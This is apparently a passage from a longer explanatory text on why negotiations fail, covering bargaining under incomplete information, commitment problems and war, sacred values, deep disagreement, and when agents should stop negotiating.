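Agents who don't know each other's limits can miss a deal even if both reason perfectly. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simple trading rule in which a buyer and a seller each write down a price in secret. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they don't trade.

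Suppose the seller and the buyer each value the object at anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely and the two values independent. Each knows only their own value. If both wrote down their values honestly, they would trade whenever the buyer valued the object more. But a seller who values it at $30 and faces honest buyers can expect to gain $12.25 by writing $30 and $16.33 by writing about $53. The higher price loses some buyers but brings in more from the rest.

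Buyers have the same reason to write down too little. In one equilibrium, the seller writes $25 plus two-thirds of their value, and the buyer writes $8.33 plus two-thirds of theirs. A seller with a value of $30 writes $45. A buyer with a value of $60 writes $48.33, and they trade at $46.67. A buyer with a value of $50 writes $41.67, which is below the same seller's $45, so they don't trade, although a deal would have produced $20 to share.

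Under these strategies, the two trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. That happens in 9 meetings out of 32, while the buyer has the higher value in 16 out of 32, so about 44 per cent of the pairs that could gain from trading fail to trade. Because they miss the deals that would gain them least, they lose only about 16 per cent of the total possible gains.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any other procedure could capture all the gains. They assumed a single object, a buyer and a seller who don't mind risk, and these further conditions:

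- Each agent knows its own value, and the two values are independent.
- The seller's value can fall anywhere within some range, and so can the buyer's, with no gaps in either range.
- The two ranges overlap, so neither agent can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile.

They prove that under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the agents trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider contributes money or some agents expect to lose by taking part. Adding rounds, messages or a mediator doesn't change this. Any bargaining game can be replaced by a broker who asks both agents for their values and then plays their equilibrium strategies for them. An agent with a reason to lie to the broker would have had a reason to change its strategy in the original game, which no agent has in equilibrium. The proof therefore only has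 to rule out brokers to whom both agents would report their values honestly.

The proof is short for values between $0 and $100. Suppose a broker arranged every worthwhile trade. A buyer with a value of $60 would then get the object in 60 per cent of meetings. A buyer with a value of $61 could pretend to have a value of $60 and gain an average of 60 cents more than the $60 buyer, because the object is worth a dollar more to them each time they get it. To keep the $61 buyer honest, the broker must let them gain at least 60 cents more than the $60 buyer. Adding up these differences from a value of zero shows that a buyer with a value of *v* dollars must expect to gain at least *v*²/200 dollars. That is at least $18 for a buyer at $60, and at least $16.67 on average over all buyers.

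By the same reasoning, sellers must also expect to gain $16.67 on average. The broker has to provide $33.33 per meeting, but the worthwhile trades produce only $16.67, so an outsider would have to supply the rest. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that without a subsidy, no bargaining game does better in this case than the equilibrium in which the agents miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals.

The theorem doesn't apply to every negotiation. If the seller's value is always below $40 and the buyer's always above $60, a fixed price of $50 works every time. Making every worthwhile trade can also be possible when there are gaps between the values each side might have. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is equally likely to be 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is equally likely to be 0 or 3. If they trade at a price of 2 whenever both are willing, they make every worthwhile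 trade, and neither has a reason to lie.

Agreeing to use an outside price, such as an official tariff, also makes it safe for the agents to be honest, but they then make only the trades that both want at that price. This no longer works when several units or several kinds of goods are for sale, as Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017) show in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*. The textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* credits Preston McAfee with finding that the theorem can fail for goods that the agents can trade in any quantity.

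The most direct remedy is evidence the other side can check, such as the neighbour's written offer for the bicycle. But an agent that gains from being misunderstood won't volunteer its evidence, and some evidence loses its value once the other side sees it.

Both problems appear in Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders thought their country far stronger and refused to make concessions. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region, and its leaders knew much more than foreigners did about their recently reformed army. Almost all historians who have studied the case closely think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and explaining how it expected to win would have made Japan less likely to win.

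If each side is sure of winning the $100, each values fighting at $80, so no split of the money satisfies both. Overconfidence similarly kept the two agents sharing a cluster from noticing the coin toss.

War can also break out when both sides know that a deal exists. Suppose A and B have equal chances in a fight over $100, which would cost A $20. B knows its own cost, but A knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If A demands $50, B always accepts. If A demands $60, B fights if its cost is below $10, because it then expects more from fighting than the $40 it would get by accepting. This happens one time in four. A expects $30 from a fight, so demanding $60 brings it three-quarters of $60 plus a quarter of $30, or $52.50 on average. No other demand brings A more, so A rationally runs a one in four risk of war.

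If B announced that its cost is low, that would be cheap talk, since B wants a softer demand whatever its cost. Fearon proves that in a game of this kind, such announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war. To be convincing, B has to do something it wouldn't do if its cost were high, such as mobilising its army, but such actions can start the war they were meant to prevent. To deter attacks, some groups even fight wars they expect to lose. Fearon mentions the Finns and the Chechens as examples.

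He doubts part of his own explanation. If leaders often misjudged their odds of winning because the other side had secret strengths, they should have grown less confident whenever that side held firm in negotiations. He knew of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way about their odds, though they often revised their view of how willing the other side was to fight. Limits in people's reasoning may therefore explain more disagreements about strength than secrets do.

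### When a promise can't be trusted

Agents can know everything about each other and still fight. Suppose a prize is worth 100 in each of two rounds. If A fights B now, A wins the prize for both rounds with probability 0.6, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to A and 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 to B. Both would rather share the prize 60 to 40 in each round, which would give A 120 and B 80.

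But B is growing stronger, and by the second round A would have no chance in a fight. B would then have no reason to hand over 60, or anything at all. The most B can offer A is the whole first-round prize, worth 100, so A fights. With these stakes and costs, A will fight whenever its current chance of winning is above 0.55.

Fearon uses a model like this, with infinitely many rounds, to explain preventive war. In his account, a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can dictate terms, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack later. German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power before 1914. Russia might have gained by promising to restrain itself in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later. He thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war but wasn't enough to cause the war alone.

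Talking longer won't help A and B, since B could later break a promise it sincerely makes now. They need to make the promise unnecessary or enforceable. If B has savings of 20, it can pay them to A now, along with the whole first prize. A then gets 120 and B ends up with 80, as in the deal they couldn't trust. B could also give up some of the strength it is about to gain, or a third party powerful enough to punish B could guarantee the second payment.

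Handing over the disputed thing can put its new owner in a position to demand more. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Losing the islands themselves would have hurt Finland much less than a war, but the Finns refused because they did not trust Stalin not to use them to press for more. Fearon notes that outsiders may think such a territory is indivisible when the real obstacle is what the new owner could do with it.

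A promise also fails if breaking it first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose two sides share $100 equally, and a fight would cost each of them $20 and give the winner the whole $100. If whoever attacks by surprise wins four times out of five, a surprise attack is worth $60 on average. No split of $100 gives both sides $60, so at least one of them always has a reason to attack. Both would still prefer the equal split to an open fight with even chances, which is worth only $30 to each.

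Two gunslingers who each want to shoot the other in the back have the same problem. People who meet repeatedly can often keep each other honest by threatening to retaliate, but a gunslinger who has been shot can't. A sheriff would solve the problem, as would anything that made surprise less useful, such as better defences. Fearon thinks the advantage of surprise is rarely large enough to rule out every peaceful deal, and that it more often narrows the range of workable deals, so that other obstacles matter more.

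### When the agents can't divide the prize

The deals in these examples divide money, but some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle leave two rational states with no deal that both would accept. He doubts that this happens often, because states can also use side payments, link the dispute to other issues, or hold a lottery. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

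Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility should count as a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. A coin toss shows why this is plausible. Suppose two princes claim a throne worth 100, are equally likely to win a war, and would each lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 40 to each and a fair toss is worth 50, so both should agree to the toss. But the prince who loses the toss gets nothing and can still expect 40 from a war, so he has reason to fight unless someone can hold him to the result.

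The coin toss for the computing cluster, by contrast, needed no enforcement, because the loser did better by yielding. A lottery for an indivisible prize works if the loser would do worse by fighting on than by yielding, or if someone can make the loser comply. Without enforcement, the princes' lottery would work only if the harm from a war exceeded 50 for each of them.

No one seems to have suggested that the candidates for the Spanish throne in 1870 take turns, with one ruling for three years and the other for one. Fearon thinks the idea would have broken too many conventions to work, and that domestic politics, rather than the nature of the throne, made it hard to share. Likewise, rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries traded provinces more easily than later governments could, because nationalism changed what land meant to the people living on it.

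### Values that are not for sale

If people regard a piece of land as sacred, paying them for it may backfire. Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), surveying 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

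The researchers first separated people who objected strongly to a compromise from those who ruled it out however much it would benefit their people. They called the second group moral absolutists. Among the settlers, 46 per cent held that Jews could never give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54 per cent treated both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes as sacred. About 80 per cent of the refugees treated the right of return as sacred.

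Every participant then read about a hypothetical peace deal that would create two states. A third of each sample, chosen at random, read a deal that demanded a painful compromise. Another third read the same deal with an added incentive. For the rest, the other side instead gave up something sacred of its own, in a way meant to add no practical benefit. The researchers ran two experiments with each group. These are the deals from one of them in each case:

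| Participants | Compromise | Added incentive | Symbolic concession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
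| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The settlers' deal already stated that Israel would take in no refugees, so the Palestinians' concession didn't change where anybody would live.

The incentive made non-absolutists less angry about the deal and less inclined to support violence against it, as a bargaining theorist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. A nonmonetary incentive also backfired in the second experiment with the settlers, where the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war.

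Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among the students, they roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust (odds ratio 0.52). If 40 per cent would have reacted that way without the concession, about 26 per cent would with it. Among the refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack also fell by about half. Among the settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell to a quarter. The concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would be carried out successfully, so their effect probably came from the gesture itself.

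These results are striking, but they concern what people said about imaginary deals. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily. Even on that test, the drop in the settlers' average support for violence was borderline. The researchers also could not assign people at random to be absolutists, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, which makes comparisons between the groups less secure than comparisons between deals within each group.

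An older objection is that such values are only "pseudosacred", and that people abandon them if offered enough in return. The evidence for this came mostly from laboratory experiments in which American students considered unrealistic scenarios. Ginges and colleagues answered the objection by studying people who had a stake in a real conflict. But they offered only one incentive in each experiment, so they can't rule out that a much larger one would have worked.

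Later work by the same circle of researchers supports this. E-International Relations quotes Atran and Ginges on a 2010 study of Iranians who considered their country's right to a nuclear programme sacred. These Iranians opposed giving up the programme more violently if the deal included substantial aid or an easing of sanctions. *What Sustains Wars*, which also draws on interviews by Atran, predicts that business-like negotiation would probably fail in intractable conflicts. That claim is much broader than the survey experiments can support, because many participants did respond to incentives.

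Practical arguments can also move some people in such conflicts. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, a study of Israeli attitudes, partly supports the idea that information about losses can help resolve them. A concrete future threat to democracy could change attitudes among non-religious Israelis. Democracy is a political value for this audience, so the finding is compatible with the idea that people will weigh one important value against another but not against money.

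This complicates the advice to make a prize divisible by adding money. The customer who was paid 5 to accept a late delivery had no reason to feel insulted, but someone offered money for a holy site may think the other side believes their loyalty can be bought. Atran, Axelrod and Davis suggest in *Sacred Barriers to Conflict Resolution* that such disputes may require concessions that acknowledge the other side's core concerns. A party can also call something sacred just to drive up the price, so there is reason to ask what it has already given up for that value.

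Two sides that refuse to trade away their goals for anything can still reach a deal if both goals can be met. Zlotkin and Rosenschein considered software agents that place unlimited worth on their goals, so that no amount of work is too much. They changed how these agents judge a deal, using a principle of cleaning up after oneself, and showed that two of them could then agree whenever it was possible to reach both goals. Conflicts are harder when the goals are incompatible, as when both sides hold the same hill sacred and each wants to rule it alone.

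### Disagreement about what counts as a reason

Two people can also fail to agree because neither recognises the other's reasons as reasons. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 1985) starts with an ordinary argument about errands. A driver takes a certain road because he wants to buy the fish last. His companion says they should go to the supermarket last, or the ice cream will melt. He replies that traffic that way is terrible at this hour, and she points out that it is Saturday.

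The two can argue because they already agree about so much. Both know the local roads, and both prefer their ice cream frozen and their fish fresh. Fogelin calls an argument normal if the parties share a background of beliefs and preferences, as well as ways of settling disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit last year can look it up. That would not settle the dispute if one of them rejected record books in general.

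Software agents need a shared background too. B changed its position on running its job first because it accepted the administrators' notice as evidence of an outage. If B had not recognised the administrators as an authority on the machines, the notice would not have persuaded it, however many times A presented it.

A disagreement is deep, in Fogelin's sense, when it comes from a clash between the principles that make up this background. He took the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared such principles to the hinges on which our doubts turn. Both people in a deep disagreement may be unbiased, consistent and well informed. A dispute can be heated or endless without being deep, since people can shout over errands, and one person's stubbornness can keep a dispute going forever.

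One of Fogelin's examples is the dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents say that quotas help some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters can accept all of that and reply that white Americans as a group wronged black Americans as a group, and so owe them something as a group. The two sides may agree on every historical and statistical fact and still disagree, because one assumes that only individuals can have moral claims and the other assumes that groups can too. Fogelin says he can't see how to settle this. He thinks that bringing the assumptions into the open doesn't help, because each belongs to a system of beliefs and habits that support each other. He concludes that some disagreements, "by their nature, are not subject to rational resolution", and that only persuasion is left.

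Philosophers have been replying ever since. Lugg (1986) replied within about a year in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, subtitled "No Cause for Alarm". Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, points out that critics have read the argument in two ways. On one reading, the way people hold their framework principles makes it impossible to argue about them rationally. On the other, argument fails because the parties lack common ground.

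The claim is easier to attack on the first reading, because people do argue about their deepest principles. Someone who says that only individuals can have moral claims may also believe that a country should repay debts from a century ago. No citizen alive today borrowed the money, so this person already accepts that a group can owe something. They may find a way to distinguish the two cases, but their own beliefs give them a reason to reconsider. Likewise, someone who believes that a soul enters the embryo at conception has to account for identical twins, who come from one embryo that splits days later. Both arguments can change what a thoughtful person believes, though neither settles the dispute.

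On the second reading, the parties can look for common ground they haven't yet noticed. Godden's *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement* uses a series of cases, mostly Wittgenstein's own, to show that reason sometimes helps resolve deep disagreements.

Whether a deep disagreement can be resolved also depends on what counts as resolving it. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, rejects the view that deep disagreements can't be resolved rationally. If resolution means that one side persuades the other, the prospects may be poor. But two people who have heard each other's best reasons may both become less certain or suspend judgement, and that is also a rational result. It may not be enough for two agents who have to act soon, since a university that suspends judgement about quotas still has to decide how to admit students.

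Barris (2018), in *Deep Disagreement and the Virtues of Argumentative and Epistemic Incapacity*, defends the pessimistic view. He says that its critics have overlooked how it applies to the resources of argument they rely on, and that in a deep disagreement each position is literally incomprehensible to the other side. This seems too strong for the quota dispute, because many people on each side can state the opposing case well, and Fogelin sets out both cases.

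His examples do support the more modest claim that a particular argument can run out of shared premises before it reaches a conclusion, but this doesn't show that no further argument could succeed. Adams (2005) asks in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep* how the parties can tell that their disagreement is deep. While they are still arguing, they can't distinguish a clash of principles from a disagreement that a shared premise nobody has mentioned yet might resolve. If they decide at the start that the disagreement is deep, they will stop looking for that premise.

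### Agreeing on what to do

Parties that will never agree on values may still agree on conduct. Fogelin observes that people take part in many ways of life that have little to do with one another. A man who thinks conserving natural resources is impious because the second coming is near may still be an expert on short-term leases, and others can discuss leases with him sensibly.

Two sides can sometimes support the same rule for opposite reasons. Supporters and opponents of quotas could both want strict enforcement of the laws against discrimination in hiring, supporters because discrimination wrongs a group and opponents because it wrongs each rejected applicant. Black and Atkinson's agents similarly chose a restaurant without agreeing on why. Such an agreement lasts only as long as each side's reason for it does. If the Italian restaurant raised its prices, one of the agents would want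 to eat elsewhere.

An agreement on conduct still needs some of the same conditions as a deeper agreement. A ceasefire, for example, is no more stable than any other promise between enemies who each gain by striking first. But the parties can accept an agreement on conduct while giving up less of what they believe. In June 2006, Ginges and colleagues interviewed Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader and spokesman for the Palestinian government. His government refused to recognise Israel's right to exist, and its leaders accepted an international boycott and the risk of assassination rather than declare that Israel had this right. But Hamad said that in principle he had no problem with a Palestinian state within the 1967 borders, perhaps with minor exchanges of land.

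He also wanted Israel to apologise for 1948 before any talk of negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general interviewed in the same month, wanted Hamas to recognise Israel as a Jewish state before making a deal. Each man could describe terms on which his side might live next to the other, but each wanted the other side to make its statement first.

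## Judging when further talk is futile

Negotiators seldom find out directly that no deal is possible. They see only repeated refusals, which can have many causes. An agent therefore has to decide when to stop without knowing whether a deal is still possible.

An agent should keep talking while the expected gain from more talk is greater than the loss. The expected gain is the chance of a deal multiplied by how much better that deal would be than the outside option. The loss includes the effort spent, the value lost through delay and any harm done in the meantime.

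Time and money the agent has already spent are no reason to stop negotiating, because stopping won't bring them back. Harm is a reason only if stopping would reduce it. Deaths in a war are no reason to end peace talks if the armies will go on fighting whether or not their governments talk, but they may be a reason if one army is using a ceasefire to surround a town.

### When another round is worth its cost

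A buyer values a used machine at 100. It believes the seller's cost, the lowest price at which the seller wouldn't lose money, is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 140. Each round of talks costs the buyer 1. For now, we assume the seller accepts any price above its cost.

The buyer offers 80. One seller in four would accept, and the buyer would gain 20, so the offer is worth 5 on average and easily justifies the round. The seller refuses, so its cost is between 80 and 140. The buyer now offers 90. One seller in six would accept, for a gain of 10, so the offer is worth about 1.67, which is still more than 1. The seller refuses again.

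The seller's cost must now be between 90 and 140, and a deal is possible only if it is below 100, which has a 20 per cent chance. Such a deal would produce an average gain of 5, so the total remaining expected gain is 1. The buyer could capture all of it in a single round only by guessing the seller's exact cost. The buyer's best offer is 95, which would succeed one time in ten and gain 5, so it is worth only 0.5 and the buyer should stop.

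One time in five, the buyer will walk away from a seller it could have made a deal with. Stopping is still correct, because finding out whether a deal is possible would cost more than the deal is worth on average.

The buyer looked at the whole remaining gain because an agent that judges each round separately can stop too soon. Inspecting the machine, for example, may gain nothing by itself but make a deal possible one round later. If the two rounds together cost 2 and have a 30 per cent chance of producing a gain of 10, the buyer should go ahead, because the expected gain is 3.

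### Sellers who hold out

Real sellers often refuse prices they could accept. Suppose there are 160 sellers with costs spread evenly from 60 to 140. Half accept any price above their cost. The other half refuse the first two offers, whatever their cost, to see if a better one follows.

Of the 80 straightforward sellers, 50 refuse both offers, and 10 of those have costs below 100. The other 80 sellers all refuse both offers, and 40 of them have costs below 100. So of the 130 sellers who refuse twice, 50 could still make a deal with the buyer. After two refusals, the chance that a deal exists is therefore 38 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the buyer counts only the straightforward sellers.

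The buyer should now continue, and it doesn't have to raise its offer. If the holdouts accept any price above their cost from the third round on, 30 of the 130 will accept an offer of 90. Repeating the offer is worth 2.3 on average and costs 1. If all sellers held out for two rounds, the buyer would learn nothing from the refusals, and the chance of a deal would still be 50 per cent.

A buyer known for persistence gives sellers a reason to hold out for a better offer. A seller with a cost of 70 may refuse 90 if it expects a third offer, but should accept if it is sure the buyer will leave. A firm stopping rule therefore saves time and makes a refusal better evidence that the seller's cost is above the offer. The rule works only if the seller believes it, and a buyer that walks out and returns the next morning with a better offer will have trouble convincing the same seller again.

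### Stopping by accepting

An agent can also end the talks by accepting the current offer. *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information* (Baarslag and Hindriks, 2013) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, which means deciding when to stop waiting and take what is available.

In the simplest case, an agent receives a fixed number of offers, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to it. It can't return to an offer it has refused, and it gets 0 if it accepts none. If only one offer is left, the agent has to take it and can expect 0.5. If two are left, it should accept the first if that is worth more than 0.5. This happens half the time and brings 0.75 on average. Otherwise it gets the last offer, worth 0.5 on average. An agent with two offers still to come can therefore expect 0.625, and should accept its current offer if it is worth at least that much.

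The same reasoning works for any number of offers. If *v* is the value of waiting for the offers that will remain after the next one, the value of waiting now is ½ + ½*v*². Baarslag and Hindriks also include a cost for each further offer in their general formula, but set it to zero for the rest of the paper. A positive cost makes a large difference, as this table shows for a cost of 0.08:

| Offers still to come | Least to accept now if waiting is free | Least to accept now if each further offer costs 0.08 |
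| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

An agent with plenty of time can hold out for nearly everything if there is no penalty for waiting, but with the penalty it should never insist on more than 0.60, however many rounds remain.

One can add an outside option in the same way. Suppose an agent could get 0.65 elsewhere at any time. If it waited for one more offer and took the better of the two, it would get 0.71 on average, or 0.63 after subtracting the penalty for waiting. That is less than 0.65, so it should leave now, even if a hundred offers are still to come. Baarslag and Hindriks left the choice between continuing, accepting and walking away to future work.

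In tests against an opponent that made random offers for dividing a pie, the method got an average of 86 per cent of the pie in negotiations of 10 rounds and 98 per cent in negotiations of 100, as the formula predicts. These averages are over 5,000 runs. The method also beat every agent it was tested against from the 2010 and 2011 editions of a yearly competition for automated negotiators. The calculation helps most when few rounds remain. Over 100 rounds, a very simple rule is almost as good. An agent that accepts any offer above 94.8 per cent of the pie can expect 96.9 per cent, compared with 98.1 per cent for the best possible rule.

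Judging when further talk is futile also requires a forecast of the offers to come. In a second test, the opponents changed their offers over time, and the agent had to predict new offers from earlier ones. One version of the agent relied on a statistical forecast that overestimated the opponents' concessions, so it held out for too much. A more cautious version assumed that the next offer could fall anywhere between zero and the top of the forecast, and it did better than any other agent that had to predict the offers. These opponents conceded on a schedule regardless of the agent's replies, so the test doesn't show how the method would do against someone who reacts to a refusal.

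### A protocol that can rule out a deal

The buyer of the machine stopped because going on wasn't worth it. Mancini, in *Now or Never*, wanted an agent to be able to work out that no deal was left to find, even if it knew nothing about the other side. This is hard with ordinary offers. Two agents choosing a time and length for a meeting, for example, have infinitely many combinations to propose, so an opponent who wants to waste time can keep making new offers forever.

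Mancini's solution adds a rule to the exchange of offers. An agent that offers two deals shows that it would accept both, so it would plausibly also accept the deals in the region between them. When there are several variables, this region is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains the offers. The other agent must then accept an offer, propose a deal inside the region, or propose one outside it and give up the region for good. The same rule applies with the roles reversed. An agent can safely leave once every deal it could accept lies in a region that one of the two has given up.

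Suppose Alice and Bob are discussing only the starting time of a meeting. Alice can start at any time from nine to eleven. She offers nine and eleven, and Bob answers with two o'clock and four o'clock. His reply rules out every time from nine to eleven, the only times Alice could accept, so she can stop after that one reply.

Bob may have been free at ten and only hoping to keep his morning clear. The rule therefore proves that the two can no longer agree, but not that they never could have. Mancini shows that it proves both if neither agent holds out. This means that each agent accepts any offer it finds acceptable and, whenever the other's offers mark out a region containing deals it could accept, proposes a deal in that region.

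The method has further conditions:

- Both agents follow the rule, which each can check from the messages alone.
- They offer only deals that they would accept.
- The deals an agent could accept have limits, and they form a finite number of regions without gaps.
- To guarantee that the talks end, an agent has to be able to put at least two deals in each message.

The third condition allows for fairly complicated wishes. In Mancini's example, Alice normally wants a meeting of 30 to 60 minutes. If she has to wait until Wednesday, she will have new material to show and wants 60 to 75 minutes. Her acceptable deals therefore form separate regions, and a deal halfway between two acceptable ones may not suit her.

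An agent can force the negotiation to end by first offering the deals it likes best and then gradually lowering its standards. Eventually it offers the corners of every region it could accept, so the other side must either respond there or give those regions up. If the agent was selective earlier, it may have to leave part of its own region unexplored, but it can make that part as small as it likes. Mancini's paper omits the proofs for lack of space.

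Mancini tested the method on 100 random negotiations over three variables. A deal existed in about 44 of them, and the agents found one in more than 95 per cent of those cases. Each negotiation took between 20 and 30 messages and less than five minutes on one ordinary computer. There were also six designed scenarios, with these results:

| Scenario | Does a deal exist? | How the agents responded to offers | Deal found? | Messages |
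| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting, first version | Yes | Neither held out | Yes | 20 |
| Meeting, first version | Yes | Both held out | No | 24 |
| Meeting, second version | No | Neither held out | No | 20 |
| Summer house rental, first version | Yes | Both held out | No | 417 |
| Summer house rental, first version | Yes | One held out, one was more flexible | Yes | 347 |
| Summer house rental, second version | No | Neither held out | No | 513 |
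| England and Zimbabwe, first version | Yes | Both held out | Yes | 80 |
| England and Zimbabwe, second version | Yes | Both held out | Yes | 92 |

In the first meeting scenario, the deals acceptable to both agents made up less than a billionth of what either would have accepted, yet agents that didn't hold out still found one. When both held out, they found none, and to them this looked the same as the second scenario, where no acceptable deal existed. An agent knows whether it has held out but has to guess whether the other has, so even a proof of this kind depends on a judgement of the opponent's behaviour.

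All the tests paired two copies of the same agent, because the method works only if both sides follow it. People would also find it hard to keep the rule against reopening options they have given up. If Bob's afternoon filled up, he and Alice would be foolish to rule out ten o'clock because of what he had said earlier. But if both expect to reopen such options, they no longer lose anything by holding out.

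### What the usual signs mean

Most negotiators have no such rule and rely on signs that a deal is unlikely. A sign is useful only to the extent that it appears more often in hopeless talks than in promising ones. Suppose that repeated offers occur in eight out of ten hopeless negotiations and six out of ten promising ones. An agent that gave a deal a 50 per cent chance should lower its estimate only to 43 per cent after seeing repeated offers. If a broken promise occurs in four out of ten hopeless negotiations and one out of ten promising ones, seeing one should lower the estimate from 50 to 20 per cent.

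Repeated offers may mean that the other side has reached its limit, that it is waiting for the agent to move, or that its negotiator needs permission to change anything. Offers can also fail to improve because the other side doesn't know what the agent would consider better. Baarslag and Hindriks report that in the 2011 competition of automated negotiators, only 25 per cent of moves gave the opponent something better than the previous bid. Many agents picked at random among deals that were equally good for themselves. So before treating repetition as a final answer, it is worth saying which part of an offer is the problem or asking who could approve a different one.

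If several rounds have brought no new information, the parties may already know everything relevant, or they may not have asked the right question. The two agents considering a Thai restaurant stopped talking while each still knew something that would have persuaded the other. An agent can test for this by writing down what it would need to learn to change its position, then asking for that. If no answer could change its position, more questions won't help.

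Shrinking concessions may mean that a limit is close, or they may be a bluff, like those of the chair seller who stopped at $126. A buyer can check by offering something other than money, such as collecting the chair that day, or by making a credible final offer. Neither test is perfect, because a seller who hopes the buyer will give in may refuse a final offer too.

A broken interim promise is more serious, but it mostly shows that the agent can't rely on the other side's word. A good deal may still be possible if its terms are easy to check. The other side may also have been unable, not unwilling, to keep the promise. For example, a government that agrees to a ceasefire may not control every unit that is supposed to observe it. This could still undermine a peace agreement that depends on the same units, but it needs a different remedy than deceit does. Small promises early in the talks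 are useful partly because they let an agent discover such problems at little risk.

Stalling can be especially hard to recognise. In *Ripeness*, a chapter on when parties to a conflict become willing to negotiate, Zartman (2000) notes that they may open talks to rest and rearm, or to satisfy outsiders who want them to talk. He adds that sincerity is hard to judge at the start, and that the parties themselves may have mixed motives. An agent can more easily judge who gains from delay. If the other side grows stronger with each week of talks, the agent can ask it to pause whatever is making it stronger. A refusal wouldn't prove bad faith, but it would make clear what the agent stands to lose by continuing to talk.

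Signs that further talk is futile often have a common cause, so an agent shouldn't count each as separate evidence. A seller may repeat offers, make small concessions and volunteer nothing, all because they are bluffing.

### Waiting for a ripe moment

The political scientist Zartman has spent decades studying why parties to a war reject a proposal for years and then accept something very like it. He argues that timing matters as well as the terms. A conflict is "ripe" when two conditions hold. First, the parties see themselves in a mutually hurting stalemate, where neither can escalate to victory and the deadlock hurts both. Second, they see a way out, meaning they believe that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one. A recent or approaching catastrophe often helps convince them but isn't essential.

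Ripeness, in his account, is necessary for serious negotiations to begin but doesn't guarantee that they will begin or succeed. Leaders may not take the opportunity, and it can pass.

A stalemate can have this effect by correcting overconfidence. In the earlier example of two sides fighting over $100, each was sure of winning, so no split suited both. After an inconclusive battle, each may put its chances at one half, and an equal split is then better for both than continuing to fight.

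Zartman finds this pattern in El Salvador. In November 1989 the rebels of the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front launched their largest offensive of the war. They entered the capital but couldn't dislodge the government or start a popular uprising. The attack also showed the country's elites that the army couldn't protect them. Alvaro de Soto, the United Nations mediator, later wrote that it had made a negotiated end to the war conceivable. Expected pain can have the same effect. South Africa's talks of 1990 to 1994 began because both sides saw a catastrophe coming.

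Pain can also stiffen resistance. While Iran held American hostages, the United States expected pressure to lead to a settlement. Iran took the pressure as proof that the Americans hadn't learned their lesson, and holding out became an achievement in itself. The settlers and refugees angered by offers of money for something sacred reacted similarly, which suggests that neither pressure nor payment works reliably on people with such commitments.

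Critics object that one can recognise ripeness only afterwards. The theory would be circular if "ripe" simply meant that talks had succeeded. Zartman reasonably replies that an observer can look for evidence of ripeness without knowing how the talks will end, such as casualty figures, statements by leaders that they can't bear the losses from escalation, and signs that each side expects the other to reciprocate concessions. *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a handbook by Zartman and de Soto, gives mediators steps for assessing a stalemate and the parties' view of it during the conflict.

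The objection is stronger if it means the signs are too hard to read at the time. Zartman concedes that the theory can't predict when a ripe moment will arrive, and that nothing indicates when a party will switch from trying to break out of a stalemate to giving in. In an earlier book, quoted in Amer (2007), *The Resolution of the Cambodian Conflict*, he wrote that the moment "may be recognized only after it has passed". Experienced diplomats also read the same signs differently. James Baker, the American secretary of state, visited Belgrade in June 1991 and concluded that Yugoslavia's leaders did not yet feel enough danger for a serious dialogue. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated in Bosnia, called this a crucial misreading.

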